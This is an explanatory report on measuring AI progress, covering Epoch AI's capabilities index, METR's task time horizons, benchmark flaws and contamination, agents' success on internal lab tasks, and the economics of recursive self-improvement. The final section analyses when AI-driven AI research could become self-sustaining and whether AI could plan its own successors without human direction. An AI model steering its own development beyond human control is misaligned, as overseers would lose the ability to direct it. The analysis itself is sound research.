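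The example had to assume the slopes because three scores are too few to work them out as well. If the hard benchmark's slope were 0.1, the same scores would put B 28 points ahead of A instead of 14. In the real index, many models have taken each benchmark, and a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores.

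Even then, the data don't determine where zero is or how large a point is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so they had a result for less than a fifth of the possible pairs. They gave the program no release dates and no information about training compute. Any upward trend over time therefore comes from the scores. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives a 90% interval for each model. (Anthropic has its own version with mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable, as a third-party reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains.)

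A single number can't describe everything about a model. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explained about 81% of the variation in scores on average. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. They also cite an Epoch AI analysis that found a second pattern in the scores, strong coding with weak vision and maths, which its author named "Claudiness".

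### The change of pace in 2024

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI estimated the capability of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 that set a new record. For each of 5,000 possible dates for a change in the trend, it fitted two straight lines that meet at that date, then chose the date with the smallest squared errors.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
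|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the change | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the change | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the change | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also compared them using measures that penalise the extra flexibility. In 2,000 resampled versions of the data, the two lines scored better than the single line 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the measure. This is fairly good evidence of a speed-up, but a related result in the original paper calls for caution. When Ho and colleagues ran their own search for accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found a speed-up of 1.95 times, also starting in April 2024.

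The slope before the change depends on few models. Only six of the 17 record-setters in Epoch AI's table came out before April 2024, and three of those date from December 2021 and January 2022, when benchmark results were sparse. Gopher, a DeepMind model from that period, scores 104 with an interval of 82 to 110, while the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is 152 to 158. If the earliest models were weaker than estimated, progress before 2024 was faster and the speed-up was smaller. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

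The date is uncertain too, and one entry may have pulled it forward. The table behind the analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 with a score of 132. A later table from Epoch AI separates two versions of this model, with 127 for the one from May and 133 for the one from September. If the earlier analysis gave the May release the September version's score, it made the upturn look earlier than it was. This matters because o1, the first prominent reasoning model, also came out in September 2024. (METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has data on task length in which Epoch AI found a similar speed-up, starting in October 2024.)

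Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve for describing the trend in AI capabilities, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test.

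It did this for the ECI, METR's task lengths, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a later version of the coding benchmark. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described progress best. The reasoning models started with a sudden gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so it was unclear from the data whether progress had moved to a faster steady rate or was still speeding up.

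The WeirdML V2 index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models taking this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of setting. The index also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of maths and programming, where reinforcement learning works best, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

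Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 (interval 159 to 166) in June 2026, and Epoch AI later gave GPT-6 Astra 167. Globaia, a website that displays Epoch AI's data, has a more recent figure of 174. It lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch AI's own tables list it at about 126. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds results, so scores from different editions are not directly comparable.

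### A lasting change or a temporary one

In the roughly two years of data since 2024, the trend line has risen by close to 14 points a year, up from about 6 or 8 before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning training produced a single large gain, because the line would then have returned to its old slope after the jump.

A more plausible argument for a temporary speed-up is that reinforcement learning on reasoning at first used only a small part of developers' training compute, so they could increase it many times over without adding much to the total. Suppose that it begins at 1% of the compute for pre-training. Multiplying it by ten raises total compute by about 9%. Multiplying it by ten again raises the total by about 80%, and a third time makes the total more than five times as large. Progress that depends on such increases would be fast at first and then slow down.

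Some of Epoch AI's estimates support the first half of this argument. Epoch estimated that reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10% as much compute as pre-training, and that the figure for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, was between 10% and 100%. By then the easy increases in reinforcement learning compute should have been running out. But no slowdown had appeared a year later. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by 12 points in ten months, or about 15 points a year. Either developers found other sources of improvement or the slowdown is still to come.

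Reasoning training may also be only part of the explanation. Scores for non-reasoning models rose from about 128 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to about 138 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. In the 13 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, they had risen by only 1.4 points. These scores have uncertainty intervals several points wide, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that non-reasoning models were improving faster as well.

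Whether the pace lasts also depends on how much of it comes from larger training runs. Ho and colleagues estimated this from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same training recipe at several sizes, so the differences in capability show the effect of extra compute alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms. On the paper's own scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms accounted for about 0.3. This means that reaching a given capability took about six times less training compute each year. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to 50 times less. If the central figure is right, halting the growth of training compute would remove a little under half of the annual gain, before any indirect effects.

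AI's contribution to AI research probably did not cause the index to start rising faster in 2024, because coding agents did not enter ordinary software work until 2025.

### Does a point always mean the same thing?

"Nearly twice as fast" only makes sense if a point is the same size everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about need not rise at the same rate. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability* (2026), comparing the index to IQ. A person with an IQ of 130 generally does better on tests than one with 115, but the test results don't show that this difference equals the one between 85 and 100; the equal spacing comes from the statistical method.

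The index's spacing between scores comes from the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. On this curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit (before the slope is applied), and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other shapes fit the data about as well. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it explained almost exactly the same share of the variation. Schools have a similar problem when they combine tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, children seem to learn faster or slower as they get older.

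Lewis accepts that changing the curve would mostly affect small details and leave the overall picture much the same. The order of the models is also fairly secure. Counting new records would avoid the question of units but create a worse problem, because a company can release one large advance as many small ones and appear to be speeding up.

His more serious objection is that part of the apparent acceleration may come from a change in the benchmarks. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time, and from 2024 many of the new ones tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Adding such tests tilts the index towards these models. The effect can be considerable even for a single model. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a general score of 155 that performs on maths benchmarks like one with an ECI of 160.

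Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, as he would expect if the newer tests suited the newer models especially well. WeirdML V2, which has a shallow slope and shows no acceleration, also fits his explanation. But he calls the evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks could really be steeper, in which case the formula would account for that and still recover the true trend. Older benchmarks could also look shallow because most of the models tested on them now score close to the maximum.

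A better check would be to give the same varied set of tests to models from before and after 2024. Lewis did not recalculate the index with only the older or only the newer benchmarks, because so few scores would remain that noise might hide a real change. For now, a real acceleration in maths and programming seems more likely than not, since three of Epoch AI's four measures show one. But those three measures are not independent evidence because they cover similar skills, and Lewis argues that METR's tasks have the same problem with their slopes.

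### Faulty problems and leaked answers

The index also inherits mistakes in its benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI checked 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote only correct solutions might score no more than about 84%. This may be why the best score at the end of 2025 fell short of the 88% forecasters expected.

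The audit also found contamination: frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers a solution can pass even a faulty test by reproducing the particular answer the test accepts. Faulty tests lower scores while contamination raises them, and nobody can tell from a model's score how large each effect is.

Epoch AI has partial remedies. According to Lewis, it can set a benchmark's maximum below 100% to allow for faulty problems. It also runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, so that companies can't improve their position by publishing only their best scores. It has no such remedy when developers train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which it acknowledges can make some models look more capable than they are. Using 41 benchmarks reduces the effect of a mistake in any one of them, but it helps much less if developers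 put more effort into many of them at once, because those scores would rise together and raise the index.

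## The length of tasks that AI agents can complete

An ECI score has meaning only within the index. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, devised a measure that uses a more familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's chart of these horizons became famous. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a Google DeepMind engineer called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

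A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The two hours are the person's working time, though people often misread them as the model's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed.

### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are the machine-learning problems of RE-Bench, which take eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.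 One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics processor. A program scores every task.

METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, on most of the same tasks. Their attempts, about 800 of them, took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it relied on researchers' estimates.

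Each model then tried each task about eight times, working as an agent. METR converted every score to a pass or a fail, setting the pass mark at roughly what a successful human had achieved.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

p = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of success, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses. The computer finds the values of h and β that best match the passes and fails. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The main difference from the ECI is that this method measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, whereas the ECI infers it from the models' scores.

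Take a model that has tried equal numbers of tasks at five lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 75% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 5% | 6% |

The best fit has h at about 60 minutes and β at about 0.68, using base-2 logarithms so that one unit is one doubling of task length. The 50% horizon is therefore about one hour. At the 80% horizon, the expression inside σ equals ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.68 gives about two doublings, so the 80% horizon is about a quarter of an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so the invented model is fairly typical.

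The 50% chance is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably solve some tasks near the horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on this first suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the model always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to hours

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From then until early 2025, the frontier horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, but only two of o1's 32. o1 was clearly better at recovering from mistakes, which long tasks require. But it gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with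 eight for GPT-4, although o1's failures were on harder tasks.

In January 2026 METR changed the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also moved to different software for running the tests, which had a relatively small effect. METR (2026) gives these horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Released | Original suite | Expanded suite (95% interval) |
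|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 (170 to 729) |

The older models scored lower than before and the newer ones scored higher, so the recent trend became steeper. The last column below shows the doubling times on the expanded suite as growth per year.

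| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, expanded suite | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The two figures for the whole period agree partly because METR reused the oldest models' values instead of retesting them. For the recent periods, METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. METR also retested fewer models than it had measured on the original suite, so the two trends are based on mostly overlapping sets of models. Even so, a change of this size suggests the trend depends noticeably on the choice of tasks.

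On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in fitting the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that the correction reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, fell from about 14 and a half hours to about 12. The earlier estimates were probably too high because too strong a penalty flattens the curve, and for a model that solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve drops to 50% only at longer tasks. The time horizons of the newest models in the January table are therefore probably somewhat too high, and the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 a little too short.

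### Running out of hard tasks

*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours even after the correction. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

The reason is that METR can't find where a model's success rate drops to 50% without tasks that the model fails. If a much stronger model had the same slope as the invented model and solved 70% of 16-hour tasks, its curve would reach 50% at about 38 hours. If it solved 80%, its curve would reach 50% at about 65 hours. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a ten-point difference on the long tasks is about three tasks.

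METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, the 50% horizon would pass one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Many readers took the result as a forecast of human-level AI within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the paper offers little evidence about that timeline and is, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. If the horizon doubled every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach 167 hours around mid-2027. But the interval for that starting point is five to 66 hours, so the date could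 easily be off by half a year even if the pace is right.

METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

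These two results are evidence against the expectation that a long coding horizon will carry over to research judgment. But they show little about the pace of improvement, because the score would stay at zero as long as no design was useful, even if the designs were getting better.

### Computer use, driving and other fields

METR's main suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared these with other fields. Existing benchmarks rarely include human timings for each task, so such a comparison has to rely on rougher information about how long people need.

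METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields, but very different horizons. In an early version of the comparison, when the software horizon was around an hour and a half, contest mathematics, science questions, video understanding and Tesla's self-driving software had roughly similar horizons. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter, or roughly a minute, possibly because models were good at understanding what they saw but poor at clicking and dragging.

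*Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people scored about 73% on OSWorld, the test of desktop jobs from the 2025 forecasting survey, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. The median time for people was 112 seconds, so a model with a horizon of more than an hour in programming was failing most desktop jobs that take people under two minutes. By the end of 2025 the best systems had almost caught up with people, although on a largely changed set of tasks, so a short horizon in one field can lengthen quickly. Because horizons differ between fields, a claim such as "AI can do two-hour tasks" makes sense only if it names the field.

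### What the horizon leaves out

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. On the invented curve above, the horizon falls from an hour at 50% to about three minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%.

METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones would spoil the result. If one task in 50 is impossible, no model can show 99% success. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the same at higher success rates, which is a reasonable guess. How useful the 50% horizon is in practice depends on how long it takes to check the work. If a test program can identify failures in a minute, someone can discard them and still save time, but a 50% success rate is close to useless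 if checking means redoing most of the work.

A second problem is that human time may not measure difficulty accurately. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR bases its task times on only those successes. If the slower people tended to give up, METR has underestimated both the length of the tasks and the models' time horizons.

METR's testers had never seen the code before, which probably has a larger effect in the opposite direction. On repairs to METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take someone who already knows the program seven to 24 minutes.

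Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

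This may explain part of the apparent speed-up. The November 2023 version of GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes, came near the start of the flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 months later, came after its end. Between these two models, the horizon doubled about every four months. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, both beyond the flat stretch, it doubled about every five months. Including Claude Opus 4.6 would make the recent pace much faster again, but the interval around its figure is too wide to establish whether progress sped up.

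The small number of long tasks makes all of this less certain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' horizons moved through the range from one to four hours in 2025, where the original suite had just 14 tasks. Kwa and colleagues argue that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together, so the slope is more reliable than any single horizon. That is mostly true, but the January revision still changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Adding long tasks also helps less than it might, because METR has human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

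The most serious doubt is about the kind of tasks METR uses, which are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic test at the end. Lee notes that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that their goals may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, even after allowing for length, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves. METR later found that models succeeded substantially less often when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

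The evidence so far suggests that messiness reduces the length of tasks that agents can complete, but doesn't slow the growth of that length. However, even the messiest tasks in the suite were scored automatically, so the results don't show whether the same is true of work that isn't.

### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

By late 2026 there was better evidence, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to agents. OpenAI's figures came from two reports, and Google DeepMind's from a chart released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these figures to argue that METR's chart, and the forecasts that rely on it, are badly misleading about real work.

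The first report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), came out in September. OpenAI had an AI agent go through researchers' sessions, decide whether each task had succeeded and estimate how long a person would have needed. It excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a researcher had stepped in at least once. In November an update with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), gave estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

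| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

Naam derived 80% horizons from these data of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

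METR has no 80% horizon for the newest models, so Naam estimated it using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five extra ECI points. At 14 points a year, it would double about every four months, which agrees well with METR's recent trend. His estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which were 33 times longer than the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, the gap was more than 100-fold.

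Part of this gap comes from the difference between newcomers and insiders. If OpenAI's time estimates are for researchers who know the code, METR's factor of five to 18 applies, and the remaining gap is only two- to sevenfold for OpenAI and two- to eightfold for Google. That factor comes from a small set of repairs at METR, so it may not hold elsewhere. Naam mentions the problem himself, but he expects a gap of no more than tenfold. His benchmark figure is also an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure. Newer models would presumably do better, so the true ratio is probably between 15 and 33.

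The two measures also differ in what counts as success. In METR's tests, nobody interrupts the agent. At OpenAI, a researcher may step in because the agent is stuck, because she has changed her mind, or because she sees a quicker way. If her help means the task no longer counts as autonomous, some of the recorded failures are tasks the agent would have finished.

Naam's other claim is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This depends heavily on the choice of 80%. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two success rates for each month in the table above (placing the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middles of the two ranges), gives very different answers at the two levels:

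| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely moved. However, two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the 80% values are far below the lengths of the tasks in question.

One explanation is that some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a vague instruction or a broken tool. Suppose this happens to 15% of the requests given to the hypothetical model from earlier. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the model must then succeed on 94% of the rest, which it can do only on tasks of up to about four minutes. Its 80% horizon falls from 15 minutes to four, while its 50% horizon falls only from 60 minutes to about 42. Better models would lengthen the 50% horizon but do little for the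 80% horizon until someone fixed the instructions and tools. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for such failures, but nobody knows how large it should be.

His choice of 80% is still defensible, because a researcher who wants to hand over a job without checking it afterwards cares more about 80% reliability than 50%. It also weakens METR's assumption that horizons at every level of reliability will grow together. But the OpenAI data don't support the broader claim that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, because the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months.

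Even that figure is biased in an unknown direction, because researchers choose what to delegate. They may avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers also give them harder tasks of the same length, which lowers it. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before, so the October tasks were probably harder than the March ones.

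## When AI research would speed itself up

In 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave agents some tasks that were part of building the next AI models, such as launching and monitoring training runs. If AI helps to make better AI, and the better AI then helps more, progress might keep getting faster by itself, as the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design an even better machine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

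Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it. As Davidson and Houlden recount in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he argued in 2013 that an intelligence explosion could last anywhere from years to seconds, based on evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth.

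### Four different claims

Written out in full, the argument needs at least four premises:

1. AI can do the work of designing better AI.
2. A better AI does this work better, faster or more cheaply.
3. Each improvement adds more to research ability than the growing difficulty of the next improvement takes away.
4. Nothing else that research needs, such as chips, data or human judgement, holds the process back.

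Good's conclusion doesn't follow from the first two premises alone. Suppose a machine designs one that is 10% better, that one designs another that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine is better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the original.

People also use "recursive self-improvement" for several different things. In the broad sense, it is AI contributing to the development of better AI, which then contributes more. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining its parts separately, roughly as follows:

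| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI helps AI research | Today's AI is an input to the making of tomorrow's |
| AI can do all of AI research | On its own, AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost |
| Acceleration is self-sustaining | Progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing |
| There is an intelligence explosion | Capability becomes infinite in a finite time |

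AI has helped AI research for years without replacing the researchers. Even with full automation, progress could slow if new ideas became hard enough to find. Acceleration could also sustain itself without full automation if a fixed number of people did a shrinking part of the work. Progress can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. Many authors use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than it is used in the table, to mean any very fast and accelerating progress.

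Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes his newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input for making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which Ball believes has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at OpenAI and Anthropic but almost none of strong recursion, because he suspects people there still mostly decide what the AI works on.

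This distinction helps answer questions about who controls AI development, but not whether progress will accelerate. A laboratory's progress could speed up year after year even if its number of researchers stayed constant and they chose every goal themselves. Ball would presumably call that weak recursion. He accepts that it could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any seen before, within the limits of the capital companies can raise.

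### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If a laboratory doubles its staff and finds 41% more improvements a month, the elasticity of improvements to staff is 0.5, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this to algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. When researchers find a way to reach that level with half the compute, A doubles. Ȧ is how much A rises in a month. The current value of A affects Ȧ in two ways.

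- **Directly.** Past discoveries give researchers more to build on, but they also use up the easiest ideas. Call the elasticity of Ȧ to A by this route a.
- **Through capability.** Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute, and that model helps with research. If the elasticity of capability to A is c, and the elasticity of Ȧ to capability is d, a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by c × d percent by this route.

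Together, a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by a + c × d percent. The growth rate is Ȧ divided by A, so it stays the same if both rise by 1%. It increases only if Ȧ rises by a larger percentage than A, which gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

a + c × d > 1

With constant elasticities, Ȧ = k·A^(a + cd), where k covers everything held fixed, such as staff and chips. The growth rate, Ȧ/A, is then k·A^(a + cd − 1), which rises with A only if a + cd exceeds one. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a alone is well below one, and studies of software and AI algorithms have also found too little direct feedback for acceleration. Any acceleration would therefore have to come from AI's help with research.

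Here are invented examples on each side of the threshold. In all of them, a is 0.4 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With AI's help, c is 0.5, and d is 0.8 in the weaker loop and 1.6 in the stronger one.

| Time to double efficiency | No help from AI (total 0.4) | Weaker loop (total 0.8) | Stronger loop (total 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
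| Second doubling | 18 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| Fifth doubling | 63 months | 21 months | 7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 507 months | 42 months | 3 months |
| All ten doublings | 122 years | 20 years | 6 years |

The weaker loop cuts the total from 122 years to 20, even though progress slows down throughout. With the stronger loop, each doubling takes 13% less time than the previous one, so infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 years in total. This is how a simple equation can produce infinite capability at a finite date.

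Real elasticities would change long before that date. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI finds improvements for only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any compute, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms and at other work that a program can check, while its usefulness in the rest of the economy grows much more slowly.

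### Fifteen percent per ECI point

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it into three factors that must multiply to more than one.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that both triple each year, so the return is one. To estimate how efficiency affects capability, they used Epoch AI's data, in which multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points on the ECI. They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They had almost no evidence on how much one extra ECI point raises research effort, so they calculated the increase needed for AI research to speed itself up, which is 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

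Tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points. Tripling it again in the same time takes three times as much research effort, so the seven-point gain must make a laboratory three times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain is roughly 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made programmers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to that 9% rate, while an average of 15% would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

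Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is probably not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger. The evidence that it is not yet self-sustaining is very weak. Engineers reported the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one behind the 16 points. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first ten points had made engineers only 1.5 times as productive, each of the last six would have added about 16%, just above the threshold.

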